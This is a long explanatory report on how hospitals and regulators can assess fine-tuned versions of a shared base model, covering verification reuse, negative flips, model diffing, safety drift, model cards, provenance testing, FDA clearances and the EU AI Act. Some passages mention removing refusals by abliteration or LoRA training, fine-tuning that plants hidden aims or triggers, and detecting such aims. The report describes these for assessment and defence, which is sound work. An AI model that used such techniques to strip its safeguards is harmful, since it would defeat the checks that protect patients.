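Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, found a way for one proof to cover other claims about the same network. Suppose a verifier has proved that an image of a handwritten digit keeps its label when every pixel changes slightly, and must now check arbitrary changes inside a patch of two by two pixels. The two sets of images differ, but as the verifier works through the layers, the ranges it computes for the patch often fall inside those from the earlier proof. Once this happens, the earlier proof covers the patch as well, and the verifier can stop. In a network with five layers of 100 neurons,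 the ranges fell inside the earlier ones for 61 per cent of patches at the first layer and 83 per cent at the fifth.

A match at a late layer saves little time, because the verifier has already done most of the computation. If seven layers each take equally long to check and 60 per cent of questions match at the third, the time saved is at most 0.6 × 4/7, or 34 per cent. Even if every question matched there, checking would be at most 2.3 times as fast.

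*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, August 2026) examined when this kind of reuse works. A stored proof can cover a new question only if it allows for every unit that might be either positive or negative in that question. When the uncertain units differ between questions, a proof that covers all the questions has to allow for so many possibilities that its ranges become too loose to prove anything. Reuse then slows the verifier down, because the verifier spends time looking for matches it rarely finds. The paper's tool first tries 200 sample questions and switches reuse off if it would not save time. On average, the tool was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier method.

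| What the verifier reuses | Size of network | What changes | Speed compared with starting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case splits (Ugare and colleagues) | 300 to 9,508 neurons | Weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits | 2.4 times as fast on average for image classifiers, 3.8 times for aircraft collision-avoidance networks; 43 times in the best case |
| Case splits (Ugare and colleagues) | 512 to 9,508 neurons | Every weight, at random, by 2 per cent | 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast |
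| Case splits (Ugare and colleagues) | 512 to 9,508 neurons | Every weight, at random, by 10 per cent | Slower for four networks out of five |
| Stored ranges, earlier method (Das and colleagues) | 1,400 to 8,448 neurons | The question; the network stays the same | 1.01 to 1.91 times as fast where reuse helped, up to 14 per cent slower elsewhere |

The networks in these trials are far smaller than a language model. Llama 3 8B, which is small by current standards, has about 459,000 neurons in one type of layer alone, and it runs them all again for every word or part of a word. For 2,000 words of patient notes, a verifier would have to track more than 900 million values. The neurons are also not ReLUs, so splitting by sign does not simplify them in the same way. A verifier also needs a mathematical definition of the property it has to prove, and nobody has one for a good discharge letter.

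The hospital's dose-checking program is a better candidate for re-checking only what changed. Ugare and colleagues point out that incremental verification of ordinary software already works on an industrial scale, because most edits affect only a small part of a program.

*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way for a supplier to prove, without revealing any weights, that a version differs from a trusted base only by a permitted type of update, such as a LoRA add-on of a stated size. A hospital could use such a proof to confirm an assumption in a contract for the base. But the proof would limit only the form of the change, not its effects, such as the loss of refusals after LoRA training in the SafeTune experiment.

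### Negative flips

Software teams usually compare an old and a new model by their average scores. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced a measure based on individual cases. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and the negative flip rate is the share of all cases that are negative flips. Suppose the hospital tests its old and new assistants on the notes of the same 1,000 patients, with these results.

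| | Old version right | Old version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New version right** | 910 | 40 |
| **New version wrong** | 40 | 10 |

The old and new versions are each right 95 per cent of the time, but the negative flip rate, the share of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, is 4 per cent. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides this rate by the new model's error rate. Here that gives 80 per cent, which is the share of the new version's errors that the hospital would have avoided by keeping the old one. Doctors who had learned where the old version went wrong would be checking the wrong cases.

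Real updates can produce many flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions fell by only 0.6 percentage points. But the newer model failed 277 of the 951 questions the older one had answered correctly, and it must have correctly answered about 260 that the older one had missed. The older model was right on less than a third of the questions, so some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses. On school arithmetic, where the models were much stronger, an update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 lost only 31 of 1,196 correct answers.

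*MUSCLE* (2024) studied a case closer to the hospital's, in which developers replace a base model and the task-specific add-ons trained for it. In some cases more than 60 per cent of results got worse, and such flips were more common when the new base was only slightly better than the old one. Summaries produced many flips because even a small drop in a continuous score counted as one. For letters, a hospital would do better to count specific errors, such as a missing allergy.

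Flips can also happen without any update if a model's answers vary from run to run. If the assistant has an independent 5 per cent chance of error each time it drafts a letter, two runs of the same version on 1,000 patients will produce about 48 negative flips (0.95 × 0.05 × 1,000). The 40 flips in the table would then not be evidence of a change. The hospital should run the old version twice and use the number of negative flips between the two runs as a baseline.

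If the assistant gives the same answers each time, testing both versions on the same notes can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose the old version fails on 5 per cent of notes, and the new one fails on those and another 1 per cent. With separate random samples, the hospital would need about 11,000 notes per version for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the rise, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If both versions are tested on the same notes, about 920 are enough, because five changed results, all for the worse, would happen by chance only 3 per cent of the time. The saving is smaller when the new version also corrects old errors. In the Llama example, using the same questions would reduce the number needed by a little more than half.

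Predicting which cases will flip and checking only those would take even less work. Sheng and Lu tried several signals, including the new model's confidence and the difference between the two models' probabilities, and none worked best for every task and update. They scored each signal by how often it ranked a case that flipped as riskier than one that did not, where 0.5 is chance. On the difficult multiple-choice questions, confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 among cases the old model had got right, but only 0.59 to 0.63 among all cases. A hospital deciding which new letters to check will not know which ones the old version would have got right, so it should expect something closer to the lower scores.

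### Comparing the inside of a version with its base

Flips reveal only changes that somebody thought to test. Researchers have tried to find unexpected changes by comparing a fine-tuned model directly with its base. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text. They recorded middle-layer activity for the first few words of each piece and averaged the difference between the models. They then translated that difference into the words it made more likely. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these included "culinary", although the texts were not about cooking. Adding a magnified copy of the difference to the model's activity made it write text similar to its training data.

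The trial covered 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. An AI agent that had these results and could put five prompts to both the base model and the fine-tuned one identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. An agent without the results managed 39 per cent with 50 prompts. Finer details were much harder to identify, and the agent with the results identified most of them for only 30 per cent of the models.

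One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, as in the experiments on subliminal learning, and the agent detected this without prompting the model. The same technique might reveal that an assistant trained on letters written by another model had acquired a preference for a brand of drug. But the hospital would need the weights of both the base and the version, which rules out most commercial models.

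Later methods need less access to the models. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares only the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next word, and it detected hidden training aims in harder cases where an earlier method had failed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read both models' answers and describe the differences. This worked about as well as a method based on internal features, and because it needs only the answers, a customer of a closed model could try it too.

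Access to the weights is still useful for finding the cause of a change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, isolated the internal directions responsible for new behaviour in ten test models and used them to reduce that behaviour. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an apparent difference between two models can come partly from the training of the comparison tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes changing the model and the data in separate stages so that researchers can tell which produced a new feature.

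Finding no suspicious difference is weak evidence of safety. When Minder and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, none of their agents scored above 2 out of 5 on average, roughly the score for naming the general topic. Broad training for conversation left little or no trace, although it changes a model a great deal. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found that every method they compared missed some hidden behaviour, and that some apparent detections also appeared in harmless control models.

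Suppose 1 version in 100 has a hidden fault. If a comparison that would reveal the fault 91 per cent of the time finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 1 in 1,100. If it would reveal the fault only 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 1 in 111. The 91 per cent in the experiment was the success rate for identifying a training topic, which is easier than finding a fault, and nobody knows the rate for faults in a hospital's assistant. An assessor can therefore use these comparisons to decide what to test, but they don't justify testing less.

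### What lowers the cost of a check today

A hospital that retrains its assistant would probably save the most by keeping its test patients, the old drafts and the doctors' verdicts on them. A conventional program could extract the drugs, doses and allergies from the old and new drafts and list the differences. If 300 of 3,000 drafts differed, doctors could read those and a random 300 of the rest, which would take 100 hours and cost $15,000 instead of $75,000. If the random 300 contained no harmful errors, the hospital could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of the unread drafts had one. A full review could lower that limit to 1 in 1,000, so the method suits a small update better than a major one.

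The hospital would have to keep these patients' letters out of the fine-tuning data and replace some of the test patients from time to time, because a team that keeps adjusting a model until it passes the same test will get results that overstate how well the model works. It would also need new test patients for the stroke unit, since the old set contains none.

To check general safety behaviour, the hospital could send the same requests to both versions, and a short adaptive benchmark would lower the cost further. Asking a language model to describe how the two sets of answers differ costs little more and may reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. A version whose refusals have been repaired needs the same checks.

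Most of this saving comes from evidence about the hospital's own previous version, not about the base. A second hospital that adapts the same base for the first time has no old drafts or verdicts to compare with. It could use the unadapted base to draft letters for its patients, but its doctors would have to review those letters first, which would take as much work as reviewing the new version's letters.

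## Surveys of specialised models in circulation

A hospital with no earlier assistant to compare against might download a published medical model instead of fine-tuning its own. Hugging Face hosts thousands of specialised versions. Surveys of them can show whether the safety drift seen in controlled experiments also occurs in models that people made for their own purposes, and how many versions the cost of assessing a base could be spread across.

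### How many versions a base has

*Safety Direction Adapter* counts about 2,700 model pages on Hugging Face that list one of four small bases as the model's source: Llama-3.2-1B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. That is an average of about 675 versions per base, far more than the 17 to 134 needed for sharing to save money at the invented prices used earlier.

But the cost formula counts only versions that somebody would otherwise pay to assess. Many published models are probably experiments that nobody will use for serious work. If one owner in 40 wanted a full assessment, a base with 675 versions would only just reach the break-even number of 17. It would reach 134 only if one owner in five did.

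Public pages also omit the versions that companies keep in-house and those that customers make through a supplier's fine-tuning service. For example, an assistant trained on patients' discharge letters would probably be missing, because publishing it could expose private information. The true number of versions is therefore higher than the public count, and the unlisted ones may include many of those that most need assurance.

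### Contradictory changes in safety scores

In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) analysed the safety of 100 models on general and field-specific benchmarks. Some were widely used medical and legal models. Others were controlled adaptations of open base models, tested alongside their bases. Changes in the controlled adaptations are easier to attribute to fine-tuning, because the maker of a published model may have changed several things at once.

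Harmless fine-tuning changed the scores a great deal, but in no consistent direction. Models often improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others. Khan and colleagues conclude that testing only the base is not enough, and that each fine-tuned model needs testing in conditions like those in which people will use it.

These contradictions make the smaller check of each version more expensive. In the controlled experiments, a few dozen requests would often have revealed a large fall in refusals. But if a version can improve on that test while getting worse on another, the assessor needs several. In the earlier example, doubling the cost of each check tripled the break-even number.

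Two studies of published medical models reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same model families. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) used high-risk medical questions and found that UltraMedical, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, had a rate of unsafe responses 59.6 percentage points higher than the model it came from. For Aloe-Beta, another version of Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 59.7 to 23.9 per cent. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer after medical fine-tuning and that Aloe was less safe.

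The choice of starting model may explain part of the disagreement. UltraMedical's rate rose by 59.6 points, so its starting model's rate was at most 40.4 per cent. The study of medical questions must therefore have compared UltraMedical with a safer model than the one it used for Aloe-Beta. It calls Aloe-Beta's starting model the Llama 3.1 8B "base", which probably means the release that had only been pre-trained. Measured from UltraMedical's starting point, Aloe-Beta would have improved by at most 16.5 points and might even have got worse. Comparisons with the pre-trained release make a version look better than it is, so a hospital that starts from a post-trained model should ignore them.

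The tasks and the exact releases may also have differed. But both studies suggest that a developer can protect safety by planning for it. Aloe-Beta's training data included medical safety examples as well as clinical knowledge, and *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* attributes the model's improvement to those safety examples. Two versions trained on general conversation became only slightly less safe, by 2.9 and 6.2 points.

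Overall risk can also stay the same while the kind of risk changes. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compared three medical models with general models from the same families, using language models as judges. On a scale from 0 to 5, all six had an average risk between 1.24 and 1.43, too close to distinguish. In each pair, however, the medical model showed less of at least one specific danger, such as risky advice about doses. The medical models in the Mistral and Phi families were also more overconfident than the general ones, while Med42, the medical version of Llama, gave less risky advice about doses without becoming more overconfident.

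That trade-off could be bad for the letter assistant, because the dose-checking program would catch a wrong dose anyway, but no simple program can detect when a confident sentence should have expressed doubt.

None of these scores measures harm to patients, which also depends on how often people ask dangerous questions and whether they act on the answers. A 10-point rise in unsafe responses might lead to no injuries if a doctor reads every draft, but to many if patients use the model alone at home.

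### Seven versions of one small model

*Safety Direction Adapter* describes a single family in more detail. A keyword filter reduced the 2,700 versions to about 1,300, and a language model then checked whether each one's page described its task, training method, data and safety. The researchers read the best-documented pages and chose a varied set, including some models that their makers had deliberately made unsafe. The final 14 models, including the originals, were nine from the Llama-3.2-1B family and five from the Qwen3-1.7B family. Because the sample favours well-documented models, it cannot show what share of all published versions has become less safe.

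The researchers used 15 benchmarks with 12,538 prompts to score models on refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, answering harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each of seven fine-tuned versions and Meta's post-trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A minus sign means the fine-tuned version scored worse.

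| Version | General safety | Cyber safety | Harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |

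General safety and cyber safety moved in opposite directions in three of the seven versions, the kind of contradiction Khan and colleagues describe. Knowledge and reasoning scores fell in all seven, by more than eight points in five. The controlled experiments usually found smaller losses of ability, but a model with only 1 billion weights may have less spare capacity.

An average safety loss for the whole family would mislead almost every owner. The paper reports mean losses of 4.9 points in general safety and 4.8 in cyber safety, but these include an eighth model, the pre-trained Llama-3.2-1B, which never had the safety training that the others could lose. Without it, the mean losses fall to 3.1 and 0.6 points. Aegis-SFT-DPO alone accounts for about two thirds of the remaining loss in general safety, and the other six versions were on average 4.3 points safer than the original on cyberattacks.

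Abliteration is a technique for removing a model's refusals, yet the Abliterated model's general safety score fell by less than two points. Either the removal hardly worked or refusals have little effect on benchmark scores for so small a model. An assessor would want to know which before trusting small changes in the other rows.

### One patch for a whole family

The same paper tests a repair that a developer makes once and distributes to every version of a base. The researchers run the post-trained original, which still has its safety training, on contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones. They record the average activity inside the network for each set, and the difference between the averages gives a direction associated with safe behaviour. They turn this direction into an add-on like LoRA's, with r = 1, which an owner can attach to any fine-tuned version and detach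 if it causes trouble.

The method relies on fine-tuning leaving that direction roughly unchanged. One earlier study found that refusal directions transferred poorly between a base model and its post-trained version, but another found them stable enough to reuse.

In the Llama family, the patch raised the general safety score by about 8.5 points on average. Fine-tuning had lowered it by an average of 4.9, so the patched models ended up about 3.6 points safer than the original. The patch hardly changed their willingness to answer harmless requests or their knowledge and reasoning, so it didn't restore the ability lost in fine-tuning. Across all four scores, it recovered about 55 per cent of the average loss.

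The patch helped the Qwen family less, recovering about 36 per cent. Those versions had not become less safe on average. Their main fault was refusing too many harmless requests, which a patch that strengthens refusal is poorly suited to fix. Improving safety also lowered the other scores more with Qwen. The family's owners would therefore need to know what was wrong with each version before deciding whether to use the patch.

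The researchers tested the patch on prompts they had not used to make it, but they do not claim it would withstand an attacker who knew about it or had the weights. They also warn that publishing such add-ons could help people weaken a model's refusals, since much of the earlier research on these directions had that aim.

### What model cards record

A hospital that downloads a version will usually find a model card, a page where the publisher describes the model. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) surveyed the cards of 300 fine-tuned language models. They chose the 100 most downloaded on Hugging Face in October 2026 and a random 200 of the next 4,900. Four of the 300 had no card. The table gives the share of the 296 cards that contained each item.

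| Information on the card | Random sample | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 65% | 34% |
| A fixed random seed | 56% | 22% |
| Evaluation scores | 73% | 49% |
| Results from more than one training run | 1.5% | 0% |
| How often training fails | 0% | 0% |

The most popular models were not better documented on any of these points. Choi and colleagues note that many of them were specialised tools, such as models for filtering harmful content, with their own card formats. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because one automated system may download the same model every night, while a hospital may download a model once and write 50,000 letters with it.

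An assessor who offered a contract covering versions made by a certain type of fine-tuning would need the training settings to tell whether a particular version qualified. About a third of the cards in the random sample and two thirds of those in the top group omit these settings. Liang and colleagues earlier analysed 32,111 model cards and, according to Choi and colleagues, found that publishers filled in the training section far more consistently than the sections on evaluation and limitations. Cards are therefore more useful for repeating a publisher's training than for judging whether to rely on the resulting model.

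Even a complete model card describes one finished model, but many organisations reuse the recipe, which consists of the base model, data, settings and software. A hospital might follow a published recipe but train on its own records, which changes both the recipe and the resulting model. Repeating the publisher's recipe with the same seed can also produce a different model if the hardware or software differs.

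Choi and colleagues trained models to detect hallucinated answers, using nine base models and four amounts of training data. They ran each of the 36 combinations 59 times, for 2,124 runs in all. When they trained RoBERTa-large on 2,000 examples, most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level and several did no better than guessing. If every failed run scored 0.5, the average would be 0.88, a score that almost none of these runs achieved. Some combinations that never failed on one task failed in most runs when the researchers adapted them to a related task.

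A hospital that used such a detector to check discharge letters might not notice a failed training run, because a broken detector that flags nothing looks the same as a working one that has found no errors. Testing the finished detector on planted errors would reveal the failure, but not how likely the next retraining is to fail. If a training recipe fails one time in five, a single run still passes 80 per cent of the time, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

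Choi and colleagues propose a "recipe card" that states the required score, the acceptable failure rate, and who chose them. It also gives the number of runs (including discarded ones), the number that failed, and an upper limit on the failure rate. With 59 runs and no failures, that limit is just under 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Doing that many runs is affordable when a computer can mark the results, but would be far too expensive if doctors had to read 3,000 letters from each run. A hospital could therefore use the card for refusals and drug names, but not for the full error rate.

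### Finding the versions of a faulty base

If someone finds a serious fault in a base model, its users need to know which of their models were built on it. A model card may not name the base, and a supplier may claim to have built its model from scratch. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a way to test whether one model was derived from another using only queries.

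The tester writes a set of short, random prompts whose next word is hard to predict. ("To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model continues it in the same way.) The tester puts them to the suspect model and the base and counts how often the two produce the same next word or part of a word. If f(x) and g(x) are the base's and the suspect's continuations of prompt x, their similarity over T prompts is

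μ = (number of prompts for which f(x) = g(x)) / T

No fixed value of μ proves descent, because unrelated models also agree sometimes. The tester therefore also measures the suspect's similarity to several control models that did not produce it. The test identifies the base as the parent only if the suspect is significantly more similar to it than to every control. Suppose the suspect agrees with the base on 62 per cent of prompts and with the closest control on 48 per cent. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance if the tester used 1,000 prompts, but it easily could be if the tester used only 50.

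Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. Of the pairs it identified as parent and descendant, 90 to 95 per cent were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true pairs. It can miss a version that was heavily fine-tuned on large and varied data, and it can wrongly link two models that learned from similar data. The researchers did not design it to catch a supplier who alters a model's answers to hide its origin.

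Suppose a health service uses 200 models, 40 of them built on a faulty base. If the test finds 85 per cent of those 40 and is correct for 92 per cent of the models it flags, it will flag about 37 models, including three by mistake, and miss six. If only four of the 200 are built on the faulty base and the test wrongly flags unrelated models at the same rate, about half of the seven flagged models will be false alarms. Staff should confirm a result before withdrawing a model that doctors depend on.

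The test shows where a model came from, but not whether it still has the fault. When the fault is easy to test for, such as confusing two drugs with similar names, the health service can check all 200 models for it directly, without tracing their origins. Provenance testing is more useful for a hidden trigger that ordinary queries would not find, or for a problem in how the developer made the base, such as training it on stolen patient records.

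## Case reports from medical device clearance and European law

To sell a medical AI tool in the United States, a company usually has to satisfy the FDA that the tool works. For most such tools, the FDA then publishes a summary of the evidence, written by the company. When one company builds many tools on the same base model, these summaries show how much the base counts towards each approval.

Aidoc, an Israeli company, makes software that flags urgent conditions in CT scans so that doctors can read those scans sooner. It builds its newer tools on CARE (Clinical AI Reasoning Engine), its own base model for medical images. Because Aidoc owns both the base and the tools, it doesn't have the access problems that a hospital has when it adapts someone else's model. If assessing a base can reduce the evidence needed for each version, Aidoc is well placed to benefit.

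### Four clearances on one base

All four tools went through the 510(k) process, which requires a comparison with a device already on the market. Three senior radiologists decided which test scans showed each condition, and Aidoc compared the software's answers with theirs. Sensitivity is the share of scans with the condition that the software flagged, and specificity is the share of scans without it that the software did not flag.

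| Tool | Cleared | Device it was compared with | Scans tested | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more acute rib fractures | December 2024 | Aidoc's earlier rib-fracture tool | 308 | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| Aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery | May 2025 | Aidoc's earlier aortic tool | 509 | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Eleven conditions of the abdomen and pelvis | January 2026 | The May 2025 aortic tool | 280 for each condition | 94.0 to 99.3% | 95.7 to 99.3% |
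| Four conditions of the chest and shoulder | February 2026 | The May 2025 aortic tool | 280 for each condition | 94.8 to 97.8% | 95.9 to 99.3% |

The rib-fracture summary (FDA, 2024) does not mention a base model. In it, Aidoc described an ordinary deep-learning algorithm whose training process had changed since the previous version. The link to CARE comes from Aidoc's publicity, which called the tool a new version built on that model. The comparison table in the aortic summary (FDA, 2025) lists only an "artificial intelligence algorithm with database of images". In January 2026, when Aidoc used the aortic tool as the comparison for its next one, it disclosed that both came from a foundation model.

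Public records are a poor guide to which devices share a base model. According to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), only two FDA summaries used the term "foundation model" by 1 May 2026, both for Aidoc devices. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA applications, lists 12 more devices that may use such models. Some of its evidence linking devices to foundation models is weak, and one listed product predates the base model its maker published. But if someone found a serious fault in a base model, a hospital that searched the summaries for affected devices could easily miss some.

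### The evidence for eleven conditions

The January 2026 tool is the best test of what sharing a base saves, because it covers 11 conditions, from appendicitis to pelvic fracture. According to the FDA (2026) summary, Aidoc tested each condition on 280 scans, about half of which showed the condition. The scans came from six US sites, and each was from a different date or hospital than the training scans.

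Aidoc set its targets in advance. For every condition, the area under the curve had to exceed 0.95. This is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen scan with the condition higher than a randomly chosen scan without it. Sensitivity and specificity also had to exceed 80 per cent. The tool met all these targets, but its results varied between conditions. It missed 9 of 150 scans with an obstructing kidney stone and 1 of 140 with an injured spleen. An assessor who knew only how well the base handled spleens would have underestimated the misses for kidney stones.

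Combining the conditions saved some work. Aidoc needed 1,769 different scans instead of 3,080 (11 sets of 280), because many scans served for more than one condition. It also paid one application fee instead of 11. A developer could make these savings with any product that covers several conditions, whether or not its parts share a base.

Testing each condition separately does not show how often a scan with none of the conditions would trigger at least one false alarm, and the summary has no combined figure. The false-alarm rates for the 11 conditions add up to 26.6 per cent, and the highest single rate is 4.3 per cent. The combined rate could therefore be anywhere from 4.3 per cent, if the false alarms for different conditions fall on the same scans, to 26.6 per cent, if each falls on a different scan. A shared base could make false alarms more likely to fall on the same scans.

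Aidoc disclosed very little about the base. It wrote that both the new tool and the aortic tool have "modules fine tuned from a locked foundation model", but the summary does not give the base's size, its training data or any test results for it. For the legal comparison, Aidoc cited the shared base as one of several similarities to argue that the two tools were equivalent. The evidence of accuracy came from tests of the finished tool.

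### Whether the shared base reduced the evidence

The next tool, which looks for a collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, a large aortic aneurysm and a broken or dislocated shoulder, needed the same kind of study. Aidoc again used 280 scans for each condition, drawn from 772 different scans, according to the summary from FDA (2026). The FDA's letter is dated 26 March 2026, although databases record the decision on 26 February. Aidoc applied in November 2025, before the FDA decided on the 11-condition tool, so it could not have used that decision to argue for a smaller study.

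The samples of 280 scans are smaller than the 308 and 509 for the earlier tools, but the base model may not be the reason. At one optional setting of the 11-condition tool, specificity for abscesses was 87.2 per cent on 141 scans, with a lower confidence limit above 80 per cent. About 140 scans with a condition and 140 without it are therefore enough for any tool that comfortably exceeds the target, however its developer built it.

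Review times depended more on the type of application than on the base. The FDA took 112 days to review the 11-condition tool (based on dates in FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record) and 101 days to review the four-condition one (*K253578 BriefCase-Triage*). Both were traditional applications for new conditions. The FDA took 38 days to review a new version of Aidoc's tool for detecting free gas in the abdomen (*K253265 BriefCase-Triage*). That was a "special" application, the type for changes to a company's own device. Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* record lists the rib-fracture tool as a special application too.

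The faster process still required new tests. Aidoc tested the free-gas tool on 394 scans, and the FDA (2025) summary reports a sensitivity of 94.2 per cent and a specificity of 94.6 per cent.

The FDA also expected new evidence when the algorithm had not changed. Aidoc had an older tool for finding blocked arteries in the brain, and wanted hospitals to use it on multiphase scans, which take several sets of images as dye moves through the blood vessels. In the summary from FDA (2026), Aidoc described the old and new algorithms as identical, but it still submitted a new application with a new study. Sensitivity on the multiphase scans was 81.4 per cent and specificity 85.5 per cent. Both slightly exceeded the 80 per cent target, but their lower confidence limits, 71.6 and 78 per cent, fell below it. The summary does not describe this tool as built on a foundation model, but the same reasoning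 applies to base models. If a new type of scan calls for a new study when no weight has changed, a version fine-tuned for a new disease should need at least as much evidence.

Sharing a base probably saved development time. Shryock (2025), in *Aidoc secures FDA clearance for AI-powered rib fracture detection*, reports that models like CARE cut development from years to weeks. That figure appears to come from Aidoc, and outsiders can't check it against the company's records. The clearance of 15 conditions within about two months is consistent with faster development, but Aidoc may have worked on them for much longer.

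For the clinical evidence, at least, the smaller check (d in the cost formula) cost about as much as a full assessment (F), so sharing saved little. Aidoc may have reused engineering documents or security tests privately, which would lower d somewhat.

The FDA could accept so little information about the base partly because the tools have a limited role. They run alongside normal care, remove no scans from the doctors' queue, and leave the diagnosis to a doctor who reads the full images. If the software misses a burst appendix, a doctor should still find it, though perhaps later than if the software had flagged it. A discharge-letter assistant has a weaker safeguard, because the doctor starts from the machine's draft.

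Aidoc's next products will be harder to test in this way. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes a feature that would write preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. Testing 100 findings on 280 scans each would require 28,000 results, each for one finding on one scan, and Aidoc might struggle to collect 140 examples of each of the rarest findings. The reports would also be free text, which can mention the right finding but put it in the wrong lung. The FDA has given the feature a breakthrough designation, which offers a promising device closer contact with reviewers but does not permit its sale.

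A shared base can also serve products in several countries. DeepHealth received US clearance in September 2026 for a chest X-ray tool that detects four categories of abnormality. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that the same underlying model already supports the company's European product, which analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year. DeepHealth still needed FDA clearance because European approval does not replace it.

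### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that expects to retrain its tools often can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application each time.

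The FDA finalised its guidance on AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The guidance applies to 510(k) applications, De Novo requests and premarket approval, and sets out when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

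For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain its appendicitis module once a year on scans from newer machines. The plan could require 280 fresh test scans, an area under the curve above 0.95, and a drop in sensitivity of no more than two percentage points. If a retrained version met these requirements, the manufacturer could release it immediately. Otherwise, the manufacturer would have to keep the old version or apply to the FDA.

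Such a plan saves the application fee and months of waiting, but the manufacturer still has to run the tests. It covers only changes the manufacturer can describe beforehand. Adding a new disease would probably fall outside the plan, because it changes what the device is for. Replacing the base model would also be difficult to cover, because the effects on each version are hard to predict.

Aidoc did not use this option for its two largest tools. Neither the FDA's record for the 11-condition tool nor the database entry for the four-condition tool shows an authorised plan. The database does list a plan for the free-gas tool, although the FDA's letter and the published summary do not mention one. The most detailed public examples of versions built on one base therefore provide no evidence of how well advance approval works for such versions.

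### European duties for the base and for the finished system

Under US device law, regulators assess the finished product. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has also placed duties on the developer of the base model, which the Act calls a general-purpose AI model. Under Article 53, the developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

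The information for companies that build on the model must give them a good understanding of its abilities and limits. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system that can include it
- its architecture, number of weights, and the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to build it into a system
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the developer selected them

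This list does not include test results, which belong in the documentation that the authorities can request. A hospital could therefore learn how many pages of notes the base accepts, but not necessarily how often it followed instructions hidden in those notes. The hospital could argue that understanding a model's limits requires such results, or ask for them in its contract.

A hospital that downloads an open model is entitled to even less under the Act. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, is exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

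The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The evaluation must include attempts to make the model misbehave. These duties are the closest the law comes to requiring a deep assessment of the base. But they concern very large-scale harms, such as help with biological weapons, and a developer could fulfil them without testing whether the model copies drug doses correctly.

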